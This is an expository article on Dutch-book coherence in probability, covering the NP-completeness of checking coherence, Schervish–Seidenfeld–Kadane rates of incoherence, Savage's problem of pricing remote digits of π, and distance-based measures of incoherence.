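# Degrees of Incoherence and Coherence Against Computationally Bounded Exploiters

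## Dutch books and why exact coherence is out of reach

A set of probabilities is coherent when no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea in 1931, and it remains the basis of one of the standard arguments that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. A forecaster (any person, market or program that states probabilities and will bet at them) is either coherent or not, and coherence can take more computation than any real forecaster has. Researchers studying degrees of incoherence, and coherence against bettors with limited computation, are looking for a weaker standard that a limited forecaster could meet and that would still be worth meeting.

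### Prices as bets

Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, starts with a lottery ticket whose seller promises to pay the bearer one euro if Spain wins the next football World Cup. A forecaster who gives Spain probability p treats p euros as the ticket's fair price, and so must be willing to buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. Both are required because a forecaster who only sold could stay safe by quoting a high price. The exploiter is the party on the other side of these trades.

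A forecaster that quotes a price above 1 is sure to lose, since the exploiter can sell it tickets for more than they can pay out. Prices between 0 and 1 can also guarantee a loss if they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose the forecaster quotes 0.6 for a Spanish win and 0.6 for Spain not winning. The exploiter sells it one ticket of each kind. The forecaster pays 1.20, exactly one of the two tickets pays out, and the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever happens in the final. If both prices were 0.4, the exploiter would buy the two tickets for 0.80 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book, and a forecaster is coherent if no Dutch book can be made against it.

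For the general case, take m claims with prices p₁ to pₘ. A possible world v makes each claim true (value 1) or false (value 0) in some way that logic allows. The exploiter picks a stake s for each claim, positive to buy tickets from the forecaster and negative to sell to it. The forecaster's balance in world v is then

s₁(p₁ − v₁) + s₂(p₂ − v₂) + … + sₘ(pₘ − vₘ),

and a Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative in every possible world.

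By de Finetti's theorem, prices on finitely many claims avoid a Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution over the possible worlds makes each claim's expected value equal its price. If such a distribution exists, the forecaster's average balance under it is zero for any stakes, so the balance cannot be negative in every world. For the converse, Mundici uses Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities. He applies it to a table of the numbers p − v, with a row for each world and a column for each claim. The theorem implies that either some stakes make every row total negative, which is a Dutch book, or some non-negative weights on the rows, adding up to 1, make every column average zero. Those weights are the probability distribution. So the rule that the probabilities of incompatible events add up, usually taken as an axiom, follows from the requirement to avoid a sure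 loss.

### The shape of the coherent prices

The theorem has a geometric reading. A list of m prices is a point in m-dimensional space. Each possible world is also a point, where each coordinate is 0 or 1, and the coherent prices are the weighted averages of these points. They fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the possible worlds. For "Spain wins" and "Spain does not win", the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the polytope is the line segment between them. Prices of (0.6, 0.6) are incoherent because that point is not on the segment.

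Mundici's larger example has three claims: Brazil wins, Spain wins, and France wins. Three claims allow eight patterns of true and false, but at most one team can win, which leaves four possible worlds. The coherent prices fill a small pyramid in one corner of the cube of possible prices. A plane separates any point outside the pyramid from the pyramid, and the direction perpendicular to that plane gives the stakes for a Dutch book, so finding the plane is the same task as finding the bets.

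Once some prices are fixed, the coherent prices for one further claim form an interval, possibly a single point. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) opens with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. If A has price 0.8 and B has price 0.3, then "A implies B" cannot coherently have price 0.6. The implication fails whenever A is true and B is false, which has probability at least 0.5, so its price can be at most 0.5. The price must also be at least 0.3, because the implication holds whenever B is true.

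### Contradictions that are hard to see

No forecaster would price both a claim and its negation at 0.6 for long, but other contradictions are harder to spot. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who holds that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Population studies find each gene in 60% of patients. A forecaster who accepts both the hypothesis and the studies prices each gene at 0.6. For each pair of genes, the forecaster also prices at 1 the claim that the patient has at least one of the two. The exploiter buys a ticket on each gene from the forecaster for 1.80 in total and sells the forecaster a ticket on each pair for 3.00, which leaves the forecaster 1.20 down before any ticket pays out.

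| Genes present | Forecaster pays on gene tickets | Forecaster collects on pair tickets | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −1.20 |

The incoherence is easy to explain once found. If every patient has at least two of the genes, the average must be at least two, but three prices of 0.6 imply an average of only 1.8. Yet any five of the six prices are coherent, so someone who checked them five at a time would find nothing wrong.

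With three genes there are eight worlds to check. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ, which passes a billion at thirty variables. Whether a shortcut exists is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length n of the input. Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while the fastest known non-quantum method for factoring an n-digit number takes a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n. A method is conventionally called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds its number of steps. This convention fails in extreme cases, since a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on any input of practical size, but Aaronson defends it because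 it has matched practice often enough for the field to rely on it. A related measure is circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates in a fixed network that turns inputs of one given length into answers. A designer may use a different circuit for each input length, so circuits can have useful facts built in that a single program would have to work out.

NP is the class of problems where one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. Sudoku is the usual example. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that an efficient method for any of them would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Almost every complexity theorist assumes that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

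Deciding whether prices on logical formulas are coherent is NP-complete. Finger shows that this is the same problem as "probabilistic satisfiability", which asks whether some probability distribution over the 2ⁿ worlds reproduces every price. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that problem NP-complete. It is in NP because, if any distribution fits m prices, then one fits that uses at most m + 1 worlds, and a list of those worlds is a short, checkable proof. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP because, when every price is 1, it asks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

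Checking coherence can be hard even when every claim is simple. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show this with three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be painted in three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For each point, they set a price of 1/3 on its having each colour and a price of 1 on its not having any two colours at once. For each line, they set a price of 1 on its ends not sharing any given colour. No claim mentions more than two variables. If the prices are coherent, then in any world with positive probability every point has exactly one colour and neighbours differ, so that world is a valid colouring. Conversely, if a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours gives three worlds, and a weight of 1/3 on each reproduces the prices, so they are coherent. Checking the coherence of these prices therefore means solving three-colouring,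 which is NP-complete, even though satisfiability for two-variable claims is easy.

A proposed Dutch book is also hard to verify. It is only a list of m stakes, but to be sure that it wins, the exploiter must rule out every world in which the forecaster breaks even. This means searching for the truth assignment to a set of weighted formulas that most favours the forecaster, which is NP-complete even with two variables per formula.

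### What the hardness result covers

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no method is fast on every list of prices, but this leaves open how often a given forecaster will run into a slow one. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found that checking coherence takes only polynomial time when each claim involves two variables and the links between variables form a tree. For the general problem, Finger describes a solver that adds worlds one at a time as needed instead of writing out all 2ⁿ. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) uses batches of 100 instances to illustrate a regular pattern in how such solvers perform on test problems. They finish quickly when there are either few or many constraints, and slow down sharply near the point where about half the instances are coherent. Most instances fall in the easy ranges. No theory yet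 explains this pattern for NP-complete problems, and the claims that a real forecaster prices may look nothing like the test batches.

Some cases remain hard even when approximate answers are allowed. For claims about which actions players choose in the equilibria of a game, *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the lowest coherent price of a new claim to within any error smaller than 1/2.

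A forecaster pricing ordinary logical formulas can also achieve coherence quickly by imagining a single world and quoting 1 for whatever is true in it and 0 for the rest. No Dutch book exists against these prices, but they are worthless. The difficulty arises only when prices must reflect evidence, such as the doctor's studies. One common test of whether they do is calibration, which requires that among the cases to which the forecaster gives probability p, the event happens in about a fraction p. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Coherence does not guarantee calibration, and there are mathematical examples of calibrated forecasts that are incoherent.

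### Savage's digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane explain why in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). The sixth decimal of π is 2 in every possible world, so a forecaster who states any other expected value for it is certain to lose. Even the trick of imagining a world fails here, because the digit has only one possible value and the forecaster has to compute it.

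Nobody can compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, so a sensible forecaster would quote 0.1 for each of the ten numerals, and these prices add up to 1. If the forecaster did the same for a long run of digits, it would be well calibrated, as far as anyone can tell from the digits computed so far. It is still incoherent by de Finetti's definition, because one of the ten tickets is certain to pay a euro and is on sale for ten cents. An exploiter would have to know which ticket that is, and an exploiter with no more computing power than the forecaster does not know this.

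Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether that would lead to a paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

Several philosophers weakened logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Ian Hacking (1967) let the agent decide for itself what counts as possible. Daniel Garber (1983) kept only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Haim Gaifman (2004) restricted the rules of inference, so that two equivalent sentences need not get the same probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a person's actual ignorance of mathematics need not match the weakened rules, and that none of the proposals explains how the agent should then make decisions. They exempt Hacking's version from the first objection, but ask what difference it leaves between coherent and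 incoherent prices. They make each point in a few lines, without working through the proposals in detail. The complexity results support them at least against Garber, since probabilistic satisfiability uses only "and", "or" and "not" and is already NP-complete.

I. J. Good suggested a different approach, in which a statistician has an assistant who sees everything and reports only part of it. In the version that Seidenfeld and colleagues work out, the assistant draws random points in a circle and counts how many land in an inscribed square. The square's share of the circle is 2/π, but the assistant tells the statistician only that it is some region. She can then hold perfectly coherent probabilities about the share and learn from the counts, and after 10¹⁶ draws the assistant can report that she is over 99.9% sure of the sixth decimal of π. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that someone has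 to know exactly which facts to hide, and that there is no recipe for doing this with a person's ordinary ignorance of mathematics.

### Ways to relax the standard

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and to measure how incoherent it is. Rounding a coherent distribution to ten decimal places and rounding it to two may both allow a Dutch book, but the two do not seem equally defective. The rate of sure loss, which is the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets, distinguishes them. The example of the digit of π motivates a limit on the exploiter's computation instead, so that a Dutch book does not count against the forecaster if no feasible bettor could find it. Logical induction, the best-known theory of this type, requires only that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unbounded profits. The example of the doctor's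 six prices motivates a limit on the size of the book, so that coherence is required only within groups of at most k claims. A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the doctor's prices are coherent within every group of five claims, but a bettor with pencil and paper could still use them to win twenty cents on every round.

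## Measuring incoherence by the rate of sure loss

A forecaster who thinks three outcomes equally likely and rounds to two decimal places quotes 0.33 for each. Exactly one outcome will happen, so an exploiter can buy a ticket on each for 0.99 in total and collect 1. Rounding to ten decimal places leaves the same fault, because three prices of 0.3333333333 also add up to less than 1. De Finetti's definition classes both lists as incoherent, without ranking one as worse. But if the forecaster sets aside a million euros to cover its possible losses on these tickets, an exploiter can be sure of taking almost 5,000 euros with the two-decimal prices and only about a two-hundredth of a cent with the ten-decimal ones.

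Seidenfeld and colleagues use the contrast between two and ten decimals to argue that incoherence comes in degrees. The argument uses only de Finetti's betting game. Anyone who counts a sure loss as a defect in a set of prices has reason to count a larger sure loss as a larger defect, if there is a fair way to compare the two. For a forecaster who cannot become coherent, knowing its degree of incoherence is also more useful than knowing only that it is incoherent. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, points out that becoming coherent often takes a lot of resources, and that a forecaster who knows how much it stands to lose can better decide whether to spend them. Philosophers have a similar reason to measure incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) describes the complaint that no human can obey the probability axioms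 perfectly, which is strongest when the theory recognises only perfect obedience and failure.

### The size of a bet

In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane treat each bet as an investment by both parties and measure incoherence by dividing the sure loss by the amount invested. They name arbitrage in financial markets as one possible application. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) sets out a more general version of the measure.

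The general version allows the forecaster to quote two prices for the same ticket. The lower price is the most it will pay for the ticket, and the upper price is the least it will accept for one. It prefers not to bet at prices in between. C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that no Dutch book exists if the lower and upper prices are the lowest and highest probabilities found in some convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members). If a forecaster quotes a lower price of 0.7 and an upper price of 0.6, an exploiter can sell it the ticket at 0.7, buy it back at 0.6 and keep the difference.

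The guaranteed loss of a set of bets is what the forecaster loses in the world that turns out best for it, or zero if it breaks even or gains in that world. This number alone is a poor measure of incoherence, because an exploiter can double it by doubling every stake, even though the prices stay the same. A better measure compares the loss with the size of the bets, and there are at least three reasonable ways to measure the size of a single bet. The forecaster's escrow is the most the forecaster could lose on it, the exploiter's escrow is the most the exploiter could lose, and the neutral size is the number of tickets. For one ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, at a price p between 0 and 1, the sizes are as follows.

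| Measure of size | Forecaster buys the ticket | Forecaster sells the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's escrow | p | 1 − p |
| Exploiter's escrow | 1 − p | p |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 |

The two escrows add up to the neutral size, so a rate based on either escrow alone is at least as large as the neutral rate.

### Adding up the sizes

Treating the bets in a Dutch book as one large bet, and dividing the guaranteed loss by the forecaster's largest loss on the whole, can give the same ratio for very different degrees of incoherence. A forecaster who pays 0.6 for a bet on a Spanish win and 0.6 for a bet on its complement loses 0.20 in every world, because the gain on one bet offsets part of the loss on the other. Its largest loss therefore equals its guaranteed loss, and the ratio is 1. The ratio would still be 1 if both prices were 0.51 or 0.99.

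Schervish and colleagues therefore require the size of a combination of bets to depend only on the sizes of the separate bets. They add seven conditions. Scaling every bet by some factor scales the combination's size by the same factor, and the order of the bets makes no difference. Enlarging one bet never shrinks the combination. A bet of size zero adds nothing, and a small change in one bet changes the combination's size only slightly. A combination of one bet has the same size as that bet, and no combination is larger than the sum of its bets' sizes.

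These conditions allow many rules for the total size, all between two extremes. The total is at most the sum of the sizes, by the last condition. It is at least the size of the largest bet, because shrinking all the other bets to zero leaves only that bet and cannot increase the total. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to total size that any choice of stakes can produce. With three ways to measure the size of a single bet and two extreme rules for combining sizes, there are six possible rates.

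The event and its complement, each with a lower price of 0.6, show how the calculation goes. Let the forecaster buy a tickets on the event and b tickets on its complement. It gains 0.4a − 0.6b if the event happens and 0.4b − 0.6a if it does not. Both are negative only when neither stake is as much as 1.5 times the other. Dividing the guaranteed loss by a + b gives the smaller stake's share of the total, minus 0.4. That share cannot exceed one half, so the best rate is 0.1, and the exploiter reaches it by making the stakes equal. If the size is the larger stake instead of the sum, equal stakes are still best and the rate is 0.2. The same book gives these values for all six rates:

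| Measure of size | Sum | Largest bet |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster's escrow | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Exploiter's escrow | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The highest figure is five times the lowest for the same two prices. A rate of incoherence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it, and only rates from the same measure are comparable.

### Which bets make the best book

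For a partition, a list of n events of which exactly one will happen, there are short formulas. Suppose the lower prices add up to q, which is more than 1. The exploiter sells the forecaster one ticket on every event. The forecaster pays q and gets 1 back, so it loses q − 1, and its escrow is the q that it paid. The rate of loss is

(q − 1)/q.

Now suppose the upper prices add up to r, which is less than 1. The exploiter buys one ticket on every event, and the forecaster loses 1 − r. On each ticket it could have lost 1 minus the price, which comes to n − r altogether, and the rate is

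(1 − r)/(n − r).

Schervish and colleagues proved that no other choice of stakes gives a higher rate of sure loss when the size is the sum of the forecaster's escrows. With three prices of 0.33, the second formula gives 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5 per cent. The earlier figure of 5,000 euros comes from this rate.

The exploiter's best bets can change when the sure loss is divided by the exploiter's escrow instead of the forecaster's. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), Schervish and colleagues consider lower prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on a three-way partition. The prices add up to 1.5, so the rate of loss is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If the exploiter sells all three tickets, its escrow is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8, which is also 1.5, so its rate of gain is also 1/3. It does better by leaving out the event priced at 0.2. The forecaster then pays 1.30 for two tickets, of which at most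 one can pay, and loses at least 0.30. The exploiter's escrow falls to 0.70, so its rate of gain rises to 3/7.

A ticket sold at 0.2 adds 0.2 to the guaranteed gain but ties up another 0.8 of the exploiter's money, a return of 1/4, which is lower than the 3/7 the book already returns. The exploiter should add a ticket with price p only if p/(1 − p) exceeds the rate already reached, which here requires a price above 0.3. Three prices of 0.5 also total 1.5, but the exploiter then needs all three tickets and gains at a rate of only 1/3. So the rate of gain, unlike the rate of loss, depends on how the excess is spread over the events and not only on the total.

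The neutral rate can also be higher for a smaller book. With lower prices of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, selling all three tickets gives a rate of 0.6/3 = 0.2, while selling only the two most expensive gives 0.5/2 = 0.25.

### Prices for mathematical constants

Each of these prices is sensible on its own, and only the combination is incoherent. A wrong price for a mathematical constant, however, is incoherent by itself. Suppose a quantity equals c in every possible world, and the forecaster will pay p for it, where p is more than c. The forecaster is certain to lose p − c, which is also the most it could lose, so its rate of loss is 1, however small the error. The exploiter cannot lose on this bet, so its escrow is zero and its rate of gain is infinite. If p equals c, both rates are zero.

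The escrow measures therefore cannot grade mistakes about mathematics by size. The sixth decimal of π is 2, and they give the same rate of loss to a forecaster who will pay 2.01 for it as to one who will pay 9. Under the neutral measure the rate is |c − p|, which is 0.01 for the first forecaster and 7 for the second. Seidenfeld and colleagues choose the neutral measure for failures of logical and mathematical omniscience partly because it changes continuously with the prices. The escrow measures do so only when each price, taken alone, is strictly inside its coherent range.

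The neutral measure also behaves better when one forecaster always does worse than another. If two forecasters face the same stakes in a Dutch book and one loses more in every world, that forecaster should have the higher rate for that book. It always does with the neutral size, but it may not with the escrows if one of the bets is a sure win for either side.

But Schervish and colleagues found no clear monetary meaning for the neutral size, whereas each escrow is an amount that a bank could demand as cover for the bet. The neutral size also depends on the units. Selling someone ten tickets that pay one euro each is the same trade as selling one ticket that pays ten euros, yet the neutral size is ten in the first description and one in the second. This does not trouble Schervish and colleagues, because an incoherent forecaster may not price the large ticket at ten times the small one. Still,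 it makes neutral rates hard to compare between quantities with different scales. For example, a forecaster could reduce its measured error about a digit of π tenfold by pricing a tenth of the digit instead.

### Tests at the 0.05 level

Schervish and colleagues applied their measure to the way many scientists choose significance tests. A significance test decides between a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect, and an alternative. It can reject a true null, and the probability of this error is the level of the test. It can also fail to reject a false null. By convention, many scientists fix the level at 0.05, whatever the sample size or the noise in the measurements, and then use the test with the lowest probability of the second kind of error.

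D. R. Cox showed in 1958 that this convention can conflict with itself, and Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a table of error probabilities. Suppose a measurement has mean 0 under the null and mean 1 under the alternative. When its standard deviation is 1.333, the 0.05-level test misses a real effect with probability 0.814, and a 0.07-level test misses it with probability 0.766. When the standard deviation is 0.333, the 0.05-level test misses with probability 0.088, and a 0.03-level test with probability 0.131. Under the convention, the scientist chooses the 0.05-level test in both cases. But if a coin toss decides which of the two measurements the scientist gets, this choice misses a real effect with overall probability 0.451, while using the 0.07-level and 0.03-level tests instead gives the same average level of 0.05 and a slightly lower probability of missing, 0.449.

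To measure the incoherence, Schervish and colleagues turn a preference between tests into a bet. They assume that a statistician who prefers one test to another would pay the preferred test's error probability in exchange for receiving the other test's. With a standard deviation of 1, a statistician who prefers the 0.05-level test to the 0.1-level test receives 0.10 and pays 0.05 if the null is true, and receives about 0.61 and pays about 0.74 if the alternative is true. This is the same as buying 0.18 tickets on the null at a price of 0.7217 each. With a standard deviation of 2, her preference for the 0.05-level test over the 0.01-level test amounts to selling tickets on the null at 0.6975 each. She buys at a higher price than she sells, and loses 0.0242 per ticket on an escrow of 1.0242, a rate of about 0.024.

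An exploiter can do better by offering other tests in exchange. Each 0.05-level test is the best choice for exactly one prior probability of the null, which is 0.7586 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.6676 when it is 2. In general, if the two probabilities are p₀ and p₁, with p₀ the larger, the highest rate from two such trades is

(p₀ − p₁)/(1 + p₀ − p₁),

using the sum of the forecaster's escrows. In this example it is 0.08341. The formula also locates the fault. Noise in an instrument is no evidence about the hypothesis, but the statistician acts as if the null were less probable when the instrument is noisier.

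Malinsky doubts that this should worry anyone who is not already a Bayesian. To build the Dutch book, the exploiter must multiply each trade by some number, and Malinsky finds nothing in a laboratory that corresponds to these numbers. A scientist gains nothing by repeating the same test on the same data, and nobody can run a test five and a half times. The multipliers could stand for the chances of running one test or the other, but statisticians dispute what follows about tests selected at random. Malinsky does accept that fixed-level testing conflicts with the classical preference for lower error rates, if that preference also applies to averages over the tests in an experiment. The practice can therefore be at fault even if scientists never bet. The figure of 0.08341 is harder to defend as a loss that a scientist would ever suffer, but it can still be used to rank procedures, which was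 the measure's original purpose. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002), by the same three authors, presents the measure as a way to tell slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

Another standard classical method estimates a proportion by minimising the worst expected squared error. It implies different prior probabilities for samples of one and of four, and Schervish and colleagues find a Dutch book with a neutral rate of 0.0011. The true maximum may be higher, because they had not solved the general problem of finding the best trades. A neutral rate for squared errors is also not comparable with the 0.08341.

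When the null hypothesis is that an effect is exactly zero and the alternative allows any other size, trading the error probabilities of the standard tests produces no Dutch book. The tests almost never miss a very large effect, so the statistician's possible losses shrink towards zero as the effect grows, and no combination of trades guarantees the exploiter a fixed profit. This zero rate does little to recommend using the same significance level for every amount of noise, because the only priors that justify doing so put all their probability on effects that are exactly zero, closer to zero than any given distance, or larger than any given bound.

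### Adding a price to an incoherent list

A forecaster that knows its prices are incoherent may still have to quote a new one. Schervish and colleagues asked which new prices would leave it no worse off.

Take a partition of three events with prices 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. The forecaster now has to price a ticket that pays 0, 1 or 2 euros depending on which of the three happens. Multiplying each payment by its price and adding gives 1.1, the value that would be the expected payment if the prices were probabilities. Write μ for this value, s for the sum of the existing prices, and x₁ and xₙ for the lowest and highest payments. When s is less than 1, the exploiter's best rate of gain stays the same if the new price is anywhere from

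μ + (1 − s)x₁ to μ + (1 − s)xₙ,

which in the example is from 1.1 to 1.3. The prices leave a probability of 0.1 unassigned, and the range covers every way of assigning it. Someone who puts all of it on the lowest payment gets 1.1, and someone who puts it on the highest gets 1.3.

The range is narrower for the forecaster's rate of loss. The lower limit is μ plus (1 − s) times the average of all the payments except the highest, and the upper limit uses the average of all except the lowest. In the example, the range is 1.15 to 1.25. Treating the incoherent prices as probabilities would give 1.1 and make the forecaster's position worse. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 1.22, which is inside both ranges. If the original prices had been coherent, each range would be the single point μ.

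The result also covers conditional bets. Suppose the forecaster must price a bet on the third event against the first, with all money returned if the second happens. Bayes' rule would set the price at 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, but any price from about 0.57 to 0.71 would avoid increasing the exploiter's rate of gain. The Bayesian price never increases that rate when the original prices add up to less than 1, and Schervish and colleagues conclude that even an incoherent forecaster can have reason to use Bayes' rule.

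This result is more useful than the measure alone. At least for a partition, a forecaster can use incoherent prices to guide the next price without first making the old ones coherent. In ordinary logic, by contrast, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so contradictory premises give no guidance about what to conclude.

### Learning digits of π

Seidenfeld and colleagues rely on this in their 2019 answer to Savage's problem about remote digits of π. They return to the example of random points in a circle, where the share that lands in an inscribed square is 2/π. This time the statistician can see the square. She knows that the share is the constant 2/π but still spreads her probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1, which is incoherent because only one value is possible. She then updates by Bayes' rule after every point, as if the share were an ordinary unknown quantity.

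A theorem covers such cases under fairly mild conditions. The starting distribution may be incoherent but must give every possible value some weight. The probabilities of the data given each value must be coherent and differ from one value to another, and the observations must be independent and identically distributed given that value. Then, with probability 1, the updated distribution concentrates on the true value and its neutral rate of incoherence tends to zero. The statistician learns about π by computing, much as she would learn about a coin by tossing it. The measure reflects this progress, whereas de Finetti's definition would class her as incoherent throughout.

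The theorem describes the limit, but convergence is slow. The error in a share estimated from random points is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so each further decimal takes a hundred times as many points. After 10¹² points, the typical error in the estimate of π is still more than two millionths. The sixth decimal is 2 only within an interval one millionth wide, so the statistician can still say little about it. For the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, the number of points she would need is about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ digits long. Ordinary methods of computing π are vastly faster, but they do not supply the independent random observations that the theorem requires. The example shows that an incoherent forecaster can learn mathematics by an orderly rule, but it does not give a practical way to price the digits that Savage had in mind.

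### What the exploiter has to know

The rate of incoherence is a maximum over every possible choice of stakes. Malinsky describes it as the result of "some clever gambler" exploiting the forecaster's prices as fully as possible. For a partition, the gambler only needs to add up the prices. For other lists, the best stakes are the solution to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with one constraint for each possible world. *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, by Nau, discusses using linear programming to identify and repair incoherence. The doctor's six prices for genes and pairs of genes involve only eight worlds, and the best book against them wins 0.20 on a forecaster's escrow of 4.20, a rate of just under 5%.

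With n yes-or-no variables, the program can have 2ⁿ constraints. A method that computes the neutral rate quickly for every list of logical claims is unlikely to exist. The rate is above zero exactly when the prices are incoherent, so such a method would also check coherence quickly, and checking coherence is NP-complete.

The gap between the measured loss and any loss that a real exploiter could cause is widest for a remote digit of π. The forecaster who quotes 0.1 for each of the ten numerals has a neutral rate of 0.9, using the sum of the stakes, because the winning ticket costs ten cents and pays a euro. Quoting 1 for a wrong numeral and 0 for the rest would give a rate of 1, only slightly worse. But an exploiter who does not know the digit cannot be sure of the 0.9, and can only pay ten cents for a ticket that has, as far as anyone can tell, one chance in ten of winning a euro.

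## Distance from coherence and whether less incoherence is better

The coherent lists of prices for a set of claims form a polytope, and an incoherent list is a point outside it. The distance from that point to the polytope is another natural measure of incoherence, and it doesn't involve bets. One way to measure this distance is with the sup-norm. The sup-norm distance between two lists is the largest difference between their prices on any single claim. A forecaster at sup-norm distance 0.01 from coherence could become coherent without changing any price by more than 0.01.

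This distance equals the neutral rate of sure loss, where the size of a Dutch book is its total number of tickets.

### Why the two measures agree

For prices p and stakes s, positive when the exploiter buys, its profit in world v is the forecaster's balance with the sign reversed:

s₁(v₁ − p₁) + s₂(v₂ − p₂) + … + sₘ(vₘ − pₘ).

T is the total stake, |s₁| + … + |sₘ|, and d is the sup-norm distance from p to the nearest coherent list c.

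No book can guarantee a profit of more than dT. Because c is coherent, it is an average of the possible worlds under some probability distribution. The exploiter's average profit under that distribution is the sum above with c in place of v. Each price in c is within d of the corresponding price in p, so this average is at most dT. The guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit.

Some book does guarantee dT. By the definition of d, the cube of all lists that differ from p by less than d on every claim contains no coherent list. The cube and the polytope are convex and do not overlap, so a plane separates them. Suppose the stakes point along the perpendicular to this plane, from the cube towards the polytope. Then the sum s₁x₁ + … + sₘxₘ is at least as high at every possible world as anywhere in the cube. Inside the cube, the sum gets arbitrarily close to dT above its value at p, since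 each price can move by almost d in the direction of its stake. So in every world the sum exceeds its value at p by at least dT, and this excess is the exploiter's profit.

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove the equality by linear programming. Every linear maximisation problem has a "dual" minimisation problem with the same optimum, and the dual of finding the best Dutch book is finding the nearest coherent prices. They credit Nau (1981) with similar results.

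For prices of 0.6 on a Spanish win and 0.6 on its complement, the nearest coherent list is (0.5, 0.5), at distance 0.1. The best book against these prices also wins 0.1 per ticket. Finding both a book with a rate of 0.1 and a coherent list at distance 0.1 proves that no book is better and no coherent list is nearer.

The doctor's six prices work the same way. They are 0.6 for each of the three genes and, for each pair of genes, 1 for having at least one of the two. The book against them yields 0.20 on six tickets, or 1/30 per ticket. Raising each gene's price by 1/30, to 19/30, and lowering each pair's price by 1/30, to 29/30, makes them coherent. The new prices fit a population in which nine patients in ten have exactly two of the genes, one in ten has only one, and the three genes are equally common. The gene prices then add up to 1.9, the average number of genes per patient. The pair prices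 add up to 2.9, the average number of pairs from which a patient has at least one gene, which is three for a patient with two genes and two for a patient with one.

Computer scientists measured inconsistency in databases of probabilities by distance, while philosophers measured it by Dutch books, and De Bona and Finger found that the two groups had largely worked separately. Their result gives the distances it covers a value in money, which answers the complaint that those distances are only geometry. It also helps with computation, because solvers that bring in worlds only as needed have handled databases with thousands of probabilities.

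### Staffel's case for an overall measure

Suppose one forecaster quotes 0.6 on both a Spanish win and its complement, and 0.5 on both rain tomorrow and its complement. A second forecaster quotes 0.6 on all four. Both have a neutral rate of 0.1, although the second seems more incoherent because it makes the same mistake twice. Adding a book on the second forecaster's rain quotes raises the profit by 0.20 and the total stake by two tickets, so the ratio of profit to stake doesn't change.

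The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that a good measure should capture the overall incoherence of a list, and that this rate does not. When an exploiter combines two books on separate claims, the combined rate lies between the two individual rates, so only the worst contradiction counts. In one of her examples, an agent gives 0.6 to a claim, 0.5 to its negation and 0.9 to a tautology, which is certain to be true. The exploiter earns 0.1 per ticket by buying tickets on the tautology, and adding bets on the other two claims would lower that rate. The agent could therefore remove the contradiction between those two claims without changing its measured incoherence.

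Lyle Zynda proposed comparing agents by which parts of their lists are coherent. As he recognised, his measure rates an agent poorly if its prices are almost never exactly coherent, even if they are all very close to a probability distribution. Staffel objects that the size of the errors should matter.

She favours a Dutch-book measure and a corresponding distance measure. In the version that De Bona and Finger adapt from her work, the exploiter may stake up to one ticket on each claim, with no limit on the total. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the Manhattan distance to coherence, which adds up the changes to all the prices instead of taking the largest. This measure is the same as dividing the sure loss by the largest bet. The first forecaster above now scores 0.2 and the second 0.4.

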